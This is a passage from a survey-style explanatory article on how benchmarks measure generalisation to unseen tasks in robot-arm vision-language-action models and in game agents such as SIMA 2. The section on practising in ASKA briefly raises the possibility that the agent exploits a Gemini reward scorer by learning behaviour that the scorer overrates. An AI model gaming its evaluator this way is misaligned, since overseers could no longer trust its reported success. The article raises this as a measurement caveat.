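VLA researchers usually train on all the tasks at once instead of in sequence. Liu and colleagues included this easier version, which scored 0.48 on Long, only as an upper limit for lifelong learning. Feng and colleagues' score of 96.2% on the same suite is progress in handling objects over many steps, even though every task is familiar. The memorisation problem arises when people treat a test of retained skills as a test of general ability.

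Newer models also handle changes better. No model in Fei and colleagues' original comparison reached 70% on LIBERO-Plus without the extra training data. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) lists 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt, although VLANeXt's developers tried many designs and kept what worked best on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% overall for a model fine-tuned only on the official demonstrations, and 96.2% with new starting poses, the change that most earlier models had failed on.

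Standard LIBERO scores don't show which models have improved in this way. Feng and colleagues' model scores 98.4% on LIBERO and 64.2% on LIBERO-Plus, while the one in *ΔWAM* scores 98.2% and 87.8%. A model that does well on one stress test may also fail another. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies 22 kinds of fixed change to the Goal suite, and OpenVLA-OFT scores above 80% on eleven of them and zero on seven.

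On LIBERO-PRO, the largest gains have come from changing the training data. Singh and Kanjilal used a program to expand LIBERO's demonstrations to 132,610 training episodes by moving and rotating objects, transferring tasks to other scenes and paraphrasing instructions. Their model, RageVLA, has only 0.21 billion parameters. A separate network detects the objects in the camera image, and the model uses their positions to help choose its actions. RageVLA averages 55% on the tests with new positions and new tasks, compared with 11% for the best earlier model on the leaderboard.

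RageVLA acts on the positions it detects. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled these positions but left the camera images unchanged, success on the Object suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. When they moved the target itself by 28 cm, the model still succeeded in 86.5% of episodes.

RageVLA averages 52% on changed tasks, twice the 26% of π0.5 in the re-run with matching instructions, but it may have been trained on some of those tasks. Its training data start from all 130 LIBERO tasks, including LIBERO-90, and LIBERO-PRO builds its changed tasks from the same set of objects and actions.

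## Robot-arm tests that hold out whole tasks

The standard LIBERO and CALVIN benchmarks test a robot arm on tasks it was trained on. A few other tests leave every demonstration of some tasks out of training, and success rates on those tasks are usually much lower. Their designers also use different rules for what counts as a new task, so a benchmark can have dozens of unseen tasks by one rule and none by another.

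### Held-out tasks in BC-Z and VIMA-Bench

In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) trained real robot arms on 100 tasks and tested them on 29 others, 28 of which appear in the results table. Each task has one short command, such as "place grapes in red bowl". Seven operators recorded 25,877 demonstrations on 12 robots. In some demonstrations they steered the arm through the whole task, and in others they took over only when a partly trained policy was about to fail.

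The training tasks fall into two groups with separate sets of objects. Of the held-out tasks, 25 mix objects from both groups, and the other four use objects from the larger group. With four or five distracting objects on the table, the average success rate was 32% on held-out tasks and 40% on 21 of the trained tasks. The 44% reported in the abstract covers only the 24 held-out tasks at which the robot succeeded at least once.

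The gap between trained and held-out tasks is small because the arm was unreliable at both. The most common failures came in the last centimetre, when the gripper didn't close, didn't let go or narrowly missed. Success also varied widely between verbs. In the same crowded scenes, it averaged 42% for placing one thing in or on another, 38% for picking something up, 18% for pushing and under 3% for wiping.

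*VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced VIMA-Bench, a simulated benchmark that grades novelty in four levels. Its instructions mix words with pictures, as in "put … into …" with a picture in each gap. Of its 17 task templates, 13 have 50,000 program-generated demonstrations each (650,000 in total), and the other four have none. Level 1 changes only the positions of the objects, level 2 combines familiar objects and textures in new ways, level 3 adds new objects and textures, and level 4 uses the four held-out templates.

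On level 4, their agent succeeded up to 2.9 times as often as other designs with the same training data. With 1% of the data, it still did better there than the other designs did with all of it. However, level 4 mainly tests understanding, because the simulator provides ready-made actions such as "pick and place" and "wipe", and the agent only has to choose where to apply them. BC-Z's robots had to produce every movement themselves, ten times a second.

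### Is "put the cup in the drawer" a new task?

Suppose a robot has learned to put a cup on a shelf and a spoon in a drawer, but has never had a demonstration involving a cup and a drawer together. Whether "put the cup in the drawer" is new depends on what one compares with the training data:

| Unit of comparison | In training? |
|---|---|
| Verb ("put") | Yes |
| Each object (cup, drawer) | Yes |
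| Pair of objects (cup and drawer) | No |
| Motion (lowering a cup into a drawer) | Partly |

Under the definition used here, the request is the mildest kind of unseen task. It would also count as held out in BC-Z. In VIMA-Bench it would fall under level 2, because it is a new combination within a familiar template. Only level 4 is labeled "novel task".

The motion is the hardest to judge. A cup is taller than a spoon, so the arm may have to lift it higher to clear the front of the drawer. In that case, a policy that copies the spoon movement would knock the cup over. A new goal can also require no new movement. BC-Z's held-out tasks include "pick up bottle", but its training data have 1,000 demonstrations of placing a bottle in a ceramic bowl, each of which must begin with picking up the bottle.

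Even so, the robot succeeded at "pick up bottle" in only 30% of trials. It placed the bottle in the ceramic bowl, which it had trained on, in 52% of trials, and in a red bowl that was new to it in 75%. None of the four units predicts this order. The robot may have learned to continue to a bowl after grasping the bottle, which would make it fail when the instruction is only to pick the bottle up.

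Nearly all of BC-Z's held-out tasks combine a verb and an object that were not paired in training, but hardly any use a new verb or a new object. Readers therefore need to know whether a headline such as "24 unseen tasks" counts new pairs, new verbs or new objects.

### AGNOSTOS and its two grades of novelty

*Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) introduces AGNOSTOS, a benchmark built on RLBench, a simulator with a large set of robot-arm tasks. AGNOSTOS provides 200 demonstrations for each of its 18 training tasks and none for its 23 test tasks. Thirteen of the test tasks, called Level-1, share a type of object (such as cups) or a type of movement (such as stacking) with the training tasks. The other ten, called Level-2, share neither.

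The same paper applies this rule to older benchmarks. It classifies all four of VIMA-Bench's new tasks as Level-1, along with the 15 in GemBench, another benchmark built on RLBench, so neither has any Level-2 tasks.

AGNOSTOS compares 17 existing models, including some trained only on the 18 tasks, some pretrained on videos of people and some pretrained on large robot datasets. Models that needed to adapt to the simulator had fine-tuning on the same 18 tasks. Each test task has 75 episodes. The table gives average success rates (%) for five of these models and for X-ICM, the paper's own method:

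| Model | Level-1 | Level-2 | Level-2 without the USB task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct, trained only on the 18 tasks | 19.0 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| D4R-Align, pretrained on human videos | 14.5 | 10.7 | 1.9 |
| OpenVLA | 16.9 | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| π0 | 21.7 | 12.0 | 2.5 |
| VoxPoser, which plans with language models | 18.1 | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| X-ICM, 72 billion parameters | 37.6 | 20.3 | 11.6 |

The last column leaves out one Level-2 task, which involves a USB stick. Eleven of the 17 existing models succeeded at it in more than three quarters of episodes, including two that had trained only on the 18 tasks. π0 almost never succeeds on the other Level-2 tasks. The USB task evidently requires little that the models hadn't already learned, although it is graded as sharing no object or movement with training, which should make it one of the hardest. Level-1 results are just as uneven, with π0 scoring 85% on a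 task with a fridge and 0% on one with an umbrella.

X-ICM prompts a language model with examples from the trained tasks, and the model writes the movements for the new one. X-ICM first turns each demonstration into text, with the object positions on a grid of 100 by 100 by 100 cells and each important movement as seven numbers. An image model predicts how each scene will look once the task is complete, and X-ICM picks the 18 demonstrations whose predictions most resemble those for the new task. The success rate over all 23 tasks was 25.2% with random examples and 30.1% with examples chosen this way.

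The comparison with π0 is uneven because X-ICM receives the exact positions of the objects from the simulator, while π0 has to find them in camera images. VoxPoser also receives exact positions, which may be why it and X-ICM do best on the remaining Level-2 tasks. Even with this information, X-ICM fails nearly nine times out of ten on those tasks.

The researchers also tested X-ICM on a physical arm, where it had to stack cups, put them on a plate and add a mango. It had no demonstrations of this task, only examples of five others, such as stacking blocks and putting a bottle in a box. In 20 trials, it stacked the cups 8 times, got them onto the plate 5 times and completed the whole task once.

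### Training on LIBERO-90 and testing on the other suites

LIBERO can also test unseen tasks if a model trains only on the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90 and then attempts the four smaller suites. *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this split to study why fine-tuning makes models worse at anything outside the training data. Training on a narrow set of robot demonstrations can overwrite much of what a VLA's vision-language model learned from images and text.

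MAPS limits how far each part of the model can move from its original weights. If $\theta_0$ is a layer's original weights and $\tilde\theta$ its weights after an ordinary training step, the method sometimes pulls them part of the way back:

$$\theta = \tilde\theta - \lambda_k\, r\,(\tilde\theta - \theta_0).$$

It does this only when the training gradient shows that the drift from $\theta_0$ is unhelpful. The factor $r$ depends on how much further the weights have just moved, and $\lambda_k$ falls steadily from the first vision layers to zero at the last language layers. The model therefore keeps most of its original visual ability while its language layers adapt to controlling an arm.

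The table has the success rates (%) for three of the four models they tested, all without any robot training outside LIBERO-90:

| Model | LIBERO-90 (trained) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA-VQ | 79 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| with MAPS | 82 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| MiniVLA-OFT | 91 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| with MAPS | 91 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
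| with MAPS | 90 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 10 |

Without MAPS, MiniVLA-VQ, the first model in the table, had no success outside its training tasks. MAPS added 8 points on Goal and 10 on Long. The other models gained less, and MiniVLA-OFT's success on Goal fell to zero. Each suite has only 100 trials, so many of these differences could be due to chance. MAPS also isn't clearly better than the simpler remedy of freezing the early language layers. With VLA-Adapter, the fourth model, MAPS averaged 4.75% on the four suites and freezing averaged 4.5%. However, freezing the same layers in MiniVLA-OFT reduced its success rate to 0% on the trained tasks of another benchmark, so freezing is less dependable.

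The Spatial suite suggests that the scores near zero have a cause other than an inability to do new tasks. One of the LIBERO-90 training tasks is "put the bowl on the plate". Every Spatial task has nearly the same goal, and the instruction adds only which of two identical bowls to use. A competent arm that picked a bowl at random would succeed about half the time, but the best model in the table succeeded 6% of the time.

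The main obstacle in Spatial must therefore be something other than a new goal, most likely the unfamiliar scene. In the previous section's stress tests, some models failed at tasks they had trained on when a target was moved by a few centimetres. To measure the effect of new goals alone, researchers would need to test the same models on trained goals in equally unfamiliar scenes.

### New objects on physical robots

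Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that many VLAs neglect instructions because of how they learn to move. These models combine a pretrained vision-language model with an action expert, a second network that produces the movements and usually starts from random weights. A demonstration contains several hundred images and actions but only one sentence, so the action expert quickly learns to predict movements from the images and gains little from the words. Training it this way can also damage the vision-language model.

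APT divides the problem in two. With $v$ for what the robot sees, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action,

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) \propto \pi^p(a \mid v)\,\mathcal{L}(\ell \mid v, a).$$

The first factor describes which movements make sense in a scene, and the second describes how well the instruction fits each of them. In the first stage of training, the action expert learns only from images and actions. In the second, Xu and colleagues add layers that receive the instruction, then train the whole model together. This order is meant to improve instruction following by letting the action expert learn to move sensibly before it has to learn what the words change.

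The cleanest evidence for the method comes from a simulated pick-and-place test, where the extra stage raised success with new objects from 56% to 84% for the same network design. On LIBERO-PRO's tests with new positions and new tasks, APT averaged 27%, compared with 11% for π0.5. On the new tasks alone, APT averaged 28%, LangForce 21% and π0.5 less than 1%. The comparison with π0.5 on new tasks is doubtful, because Xu and colleagues' figures for π0.5 are almost the same as the public leaderboard's, and π0.5 scored 26% in the re-run with matching instructions described in the previous section. APT's advantage over π0.5 on new tasks may be very small.

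The physical tests don't have this problem, since Xu and colleagues ran both models themselves. Each had 30 demonstrations of the task for fine-tuning, and then had to pick up a named object and put it in or on a named container. The table gives successes out of trials:

| Setting | π0.5 | APT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained objects | 27/30 | 29/30 |
| New objects | 11/20 | 17/20 |
| New objects and containers | 9/20 | 16/20 |
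| New objects, containers and surroundings | 16/40 | 28/40 |

Across the three harder settings, APT succeeded in 76% of trials and π0.5 in 45%, a difference too large to be chance. When other objects surrounded the target and the arm had to push them aside first, APT succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on new objects and π0.5 in 7.

These tasks are new in their objects, which appeared in neither model's fine-tuning demonstrations, but not in their verbs or kinds of movement, since the robot always picks something up and puts it down. They are therefore much closer to BC-Z's "place bottle in red bowl" than to AGNOSTOS's Level-2 tasks. The results still suggest progress at this easier level, because BC-Z needed 100 training tasks and placed familiar objects in new combinations less than half the time.

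Huang and colleagues also tested MAPS on a physical arm, with 600 demonstrations of four tasks and one altered version of each. MAPS raised average success on the altered versions from 22.5% to 52.5%. Only two of the alterations change what the instruction asks for. One swaps a Coke can for a Red Bull can, and the other uses cups of other colours. MAPS raised success from 50% to 100% with the new can and from 0% to 20% with the new cups. These estimates are rough because each task had only ten trials. The same model lifted the Coke can, which it had seen in training, only half the time.

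### Checking that a task was absent from training

All of these tests depend on knowing which tasks a model was trained on. This was fairly easy for BC-Z, where one team collected all the robot data, but it is much harder for a model such as OpenVLA, which was pretrained on 970,000 episodes. To show that "put the cup in the drawer" is new, someone would have to search those episodes for any cup, mug or beaker going into a drawer, including episodes where the recorded instruction is only "tidy up".

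Three AGNOSTOS test tasks, involving a fridge, a microwave and a laptop, overlapped with the training tasks of two models, 3D-LOTUS and 3D-LOTUS++, so the results leave out those scores. π0, which had large-scale training on several kinds of real robot, scored 85% on the fridge task, by far the best result. Models trained only on the benchmark's 18 training tasks reached at most 56%. The score alone can't show whether π0 is better at applying its training to new tasks or had already been trained on fridge doors with a real robot.

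Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by using no robot data except LIBERO-90, so their models were trained on much less robot data than the ones people would want to use. However, SpatialVLA, which they fine-tuned on LIBERO-90 instead of training it there from the start, also averaged only 0.5% on the other suites.

Uncertainty about pretraining data matters more for high scores than for low ones. If π0's pretraining had included some of AGNOSTOS's Level-2 tasks, its true success rate on unseen tasks would probably be even lower than 12%, so the conclusion that it transfers poorly would stand. But a model that succeeds at nearly every task might have either transferred its skills or already trained on those tasks.

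*RoboLab* (2026) tests policies built for real robots on 120 simulated tasks, with instructions that involve colours, counting, spatial relations or stacking. On the leaderboard that NVIDIA maintains, the best system in early December 2026 was AMP1, an agent built on a language model, which succeeded in 2,579 of 3,000 episodes, or 86.0%. The best vision-language-action model succeeded in 49.2%, π0.5 in 28.0% and π0 in 5.0%. NVIDIA reports that the rankings correlate strongly with those of RoboArena, a benchmark on physical robots, so the differences probably aren't peculiar to the simulator.

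The leaderboard lists each system's type, sensors and, for most, size and memory use, but not the tasks it trained on. AMP1's 86% is therefore strong evidence that it can carry out varied instructions, but much weaker evidence that it can do unseen tasks. *RoboDojo* (2026) has 42 simulated and 18 physical tasks, some in categories called "Generalization" and "Open", but even a task in these categories is unseen only for a model that was never given a demonstration of it.

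## SIMA 2, tested on new tasks and on new games

Each gameplay recording comes from one game, so researchers can keep a whole game out of training more easily than a single robot-arm task. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) tested an agent in the games it had trained on and, separately, in games it had not trained on.

Google DeepMind (2024) designed the first version of SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) to carry out instructions in many games, unlike the strategy-game agents, which play to win. SIMA 1 learned over 600 short skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* (2025). SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's Gemini model.

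### How SIMA 2 learned to play

The agent gets an instruction and recent images of the screen, but has no access to the game's internal state. It replies in text, which a program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. The text can also contain reasoning or a message to the user. The agent trained in three research simulators and seven commercial games, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3.

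Recordings of people playing make up most of the training data. Some players roamed freely and described afterwards what they had done. Others worked in pairs, one giving live instructions and the other playing, much as in MiniRTS. Still others started from a saved point in the game with a specific request. The language is therefore mostly natural, though Gemini models added labels and wrote reasoning and dialogue for a small set of examples. The SIMA Team give no totals for instructions, hours or vocabulary, which rules out a size comparison with the other benchmarks.

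After imitation learning, SIMA 2 was trained with reinforcement learning in the training environments. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and an automatic check of the result. People who explored a game from a random starting point suggested many of these tasks. SIMA 2 therefore learned from demonstrations and rewards, but none came from the held-out games.

Fine-tuning on key presses can damage a language model, much as fine-tuning on robot demonstrations can damage a VLA. To limit this, the team mixed ordinary Gemini training data into the gameplay data. The agent still scored about 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics benchmark and 20% lower on a science one, in relative terms, which the team calls a minor regression. It kept enough of the original model's language ability to follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay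 instructions were in English. The team gives only examples of this, without scores. By comparison, translating the instructions made robot arms fail most of LIBERO's Goal suite.

### Familiar games from new starting points

The team describe the tests in the training games as held-out tasks. They say they held out the starting states, which are saved checkpoints absent from the training data, but they don't say they held out any goals. "Craft a stone axe" appears in the paper both as a request given to players whose games were recorded and as an example of what the evaluation covers. Some of those recordings may have been used only for evaluation, so the overlap with training isn't certain. But by the definition used here, many of these tests are probably new configurations of trained tasks, like the shuffled rooms of BabyAI.

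The tasks cover skills such as navigation, using menus, gathering resources, building and combat. In the research simulators, a program checks the state of the world to decide whether the agent succeeded. Commercial games rarely expose their state, so either a program looks for text on the screen, such as a message that an item has arrived, or five people judge a video. For some tasks the text has to stay visible for several seconds, and for others the agent fails if it keeps acting after it has finished. Both rules make it harder for an agent to pass by reaching the goal by chance, but the team report no run without the instruction, which would measure this directly.

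SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced players who had the same time limits. People did better without these limits, some of which were as short as three seconds. Combat remained a weak point. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly.

### Games absent from training

For its main test of new games, the team used ASKA, a Viking survival game, and 50 tasks from MineDojo, a set of written tasks in Minecraft. The table compares them with the training environments:

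| Where | Tasks | SIMA 1 | SIMA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training environments | Many skills, from new starting states | About half of SIMA 2's success rate | Close to the human rate | Experienced players |
| Minecraft | 50 tasks in combat, harvesting and crafting | Completed 2 of the 50 | Completed 26 of the 50 | Newcomers: about 19% success on 16 tasks |
| ASKA | Automatically checked tasks, such as opening the map | Mostly limited to the simplest | More than 10 points above SIMA 1 | Newcomers: about 32% success on 25 tasks |

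SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 Minecraft tasks at least once. Each task has 15 versions with different random seeds, 750 in total, so the agent's success rate could be anywhere from 3.5%, if it completed each of the 26 tasks only once, to 52%, if it never failed at any of them. Its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's, which rules out the lowest part of that range.

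The human scores also measure different things, because the players in the training games already knew the game. For the held-out games, the team recruited people who had played other video games and gave them written notes on the controls. They counted only first attempts, because newcomers learned the game within two or three tasks. The team conclude that the agent's first attempts are approaching a newcomer's, but warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly.

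A new game can involve familiar goals. One of the ASKA examples is "Find a campfire", which SIMA 1 failed even though its training games included campfires. This is a familiar kind of goal in an unseen environment, much like Room-to-Room, where agents follow the same kind of route in a new building. The paper doesn't separate the ASKA or Minecraft scores into goals that resemble trained ones and goals that don't, so readers can't tell from the scores how much of the difficulty comes from each.

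The clearest new mechanic is in The Gunk, an adventure game in which the player clears up slime with a suction tool. SIMA 2 inferred from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it had to hold down the mouse button. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game, but a person chose each instruction. The team report no success rate.

### Practising in ASKA with generated tasks and rewards

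The team then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without any human demonstrations. A separate Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. A score of 50 or more counted as success. The team had adjusted the scoring prompt so that the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. The agent trained on its own scored attempts, then played again to produce more.

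In the first experiment, people supplied a fixed list of tasks, such as "Gather the berries" and "Extinguish the campfire". SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours. However, the same Gemini scorer produced both the training rewards and these results, so some of the improvement, and some of SIMA 2's lead over people, could come from behaviour that the scorer overrates.

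In the second experiment, another Gemini model also invented the tasks. Its prompt emphasized skills that help a player progress, and it used evaluation results to assign more practice where the agent was weak, such as in ASKA's unusual crafting menu. People then gave the improved agent instructions, and within an hour of play it built a shelter, progressing much further than the original SIMA 2. This is better evidence of real improvement, since whether the agent built a shelter doesn't depend on the scorer's rating.

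The agent received model-generated rewards in a held-out game in both experiments, and model-generated tasks in the second. A reward is supervision whether a person, a program or another model assigns it, so ASKA is a training game for the improved agent, and each task it practised for reward is a trained task. The earlier ASKA scores remain valid because they belong to an agent that had not practised there. Google DeepMind describes this training as learning in "previously unseen worlds", which is accurate only in the sense that the agent had not seen those worlds before the training began.

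A researcher could still test the improved agent on unseen tasks in ASKA by logging everything it practised and choosing goals that aren't in the log. The team ran a test closer to this in Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive 3D world from a description or picture. SIMA 2 practised tasks in generated urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then attempted tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the practised tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the held-out ones. The agent had no rewards for the held-out tasks, so those gains are evidence of transfer. But most tasks in both groups involve walking to something, so the test has new places and objects rather than a new kind of goal.

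### What Gemini already knew

Minecraft was absent from SIMA 2's gameplay training, but Gemini had very likely been trained on a great deal of text and many images about it. The SIMA Team chose MineDojo partly to see how far the agent could use Gemini's prior understanding of the game's visuals and terms. They suspect that SIMA 1, which had learned language from scratch, failed in Minecraft partly because it lacked such knowledge. The Minecraft result is therefore good evidence that an agent can turn knowledge about a game into actions, but much weaker evidence about how it would cope with a game that nobody had described to it.

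ASKA is meant to fill that gap. It has been on sale only since June 2024, in an early version, and the team treat it as entirely new to Gemini as well. This is more likely to be true of ASKA than of Minecraft, but it isn't certain. The paper appeared about a year and a half later and doesn't say when Gemini's pretraining data end, so the data could include some guides or reviews of ASKA.

Knowing about a game is not enough to play it. Without the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. Several of those games are well known, so both models had probably read about them. The output format, which required considerable work on the prompts, may explain some of the failures. The same baseline for ASKA and Minecraft would help, because comparing the results on the two games might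 show how much Gemini's knowledge contributes.

A wiki page on how to make a pickaxe isn't supervision, but video is harder to classify because some videos show the player's actions. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of public gameplay videos in which a picture of a gamepad shows which buttons the player is pressing. They extracted the actions and trained an agent on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Pretraining on web video could have included demonstrations like these, with the actions visible, without anyone intending it.

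Agents with prior knowledge of Minecraft can complete much longer tasks when they use a different interface. In October 2026, four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished the game on the easy setting, defeating the Ender Dragon after 27 hours and 605 deaths. *Des agents IA de Google DeepMind ont bouclé Minecraft en 27 heures* (Claudel, 2026) explains that they never saw the screen or pressed a key. They played through 2,783 programs that they wrote themselves. This task is far longer than any in SIMA 2's test, but the agents did not need to play from the screen by pressing keys, which SIMA 2 had to learn. Minecraft is also one of the most familiar games.

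### Worlds and rules that are new to the model

Newly generated worlds are a stricter control because no dataset can contain a scene that Genie 3 has only just produced, so an agent can't have memorised its layout. The agent could still have learned what a mushroom looks like and what "go to" means. Generated worlds also have no internal state that a program could check, so the Genie 3 experiment relied on Gemini's scores.

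The worlds may also change while the agent is in them. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a newer generator with sound and more advanced physics. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and details can still drift over time. If the agent is told to return to a tower that has vanished, it isn't responsible for the failure.

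New rules and new scenery test different things. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) uses unpublished games, but notes that ideas in them, such as pathfinding, are still familiar to the models. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) generates new games to test planning algorithms on rules they weren't designed for. Neither paper tests agents that follow instructions on a screen, but the same approach would suit them.

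Google DeepMind may get a chance to do this. In August 2026, SIMA 2 was still the version that Moufarek and Bolton (2026) described in *From Atari to EVE Online*, an article about the company's partnership with the maker of the EVE space games. The research begins in an offline copy of EVE Online, a game players have been able to write about since 2003. A later stage uses EVE Frontier, where the rules of the world can change. If the developers changed a rule after a model's pretraining ended, an agent relying on old guides would get that rule wrong.

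### Other tests across many games

Most benchmarks that cover several games lack SIMA 2's two settings. BALROG, from 2024, tests language models on six games that use text or a 2D grid. It provides no training data, so it has no set of games that models were trained on to compare with new ones. If a model fails at NetHack, a complicated dungeon game in BALROG, its score alone can't show whether the game was unfamiliar or just hard.

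*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 language models on 12 commercial games, including Pokémon Red, StarCraft II and Minecraft. The paper also releases recordings of stronger language models playing all 12, and reports that training smaller models on such recordings helped them even in games outside the training data. But these games are famous, so none would be as new to a model as a private game. The interface also automates much of the play. In Super Mario, for instance, Mario runs to the right automatically and the model only picks how high he jumps.

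Magne and colleagues use "unseen" differently when they say their agent transfers to "unseen games". They held one game out of pretraining and then fine-tuned the agent on recordings of it. With 30 hours of recordings, the agent succeeded up to 52% more often, in relative terms, than one trained from scratch on the same data. This shows that pretraining makes a new game quicker to learn. It isn't a zero-shot result, since 30 hours of demonstrations is a lot of supervision. The agent also doesn't take instructions.

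*GameWorld* (2026) is broader, with 170 tasks in 34 games, and tests 13 models through two kinds of interface. The game pauses while the model generates its next action, and each task allows at most 100 actions. SIMA 2 has to act while the game keeps running, which Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, calls "hard mode" in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that even when the game pauses, agents often make progress towards an objective without reaching it.

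Models become more familiar with any fixed list of games as people write about the games and post recordings. *AI GameStore* (2026) therefore proposes drawing tests from all the games that people have designed or might design, and describes its own benchmark as a very small first step. A steady supply of new games would let researchers test models on games that are not in the pretraining data, but they would still have to check which goals a trained agent such as SIMA 2 had already practised elsewhere.
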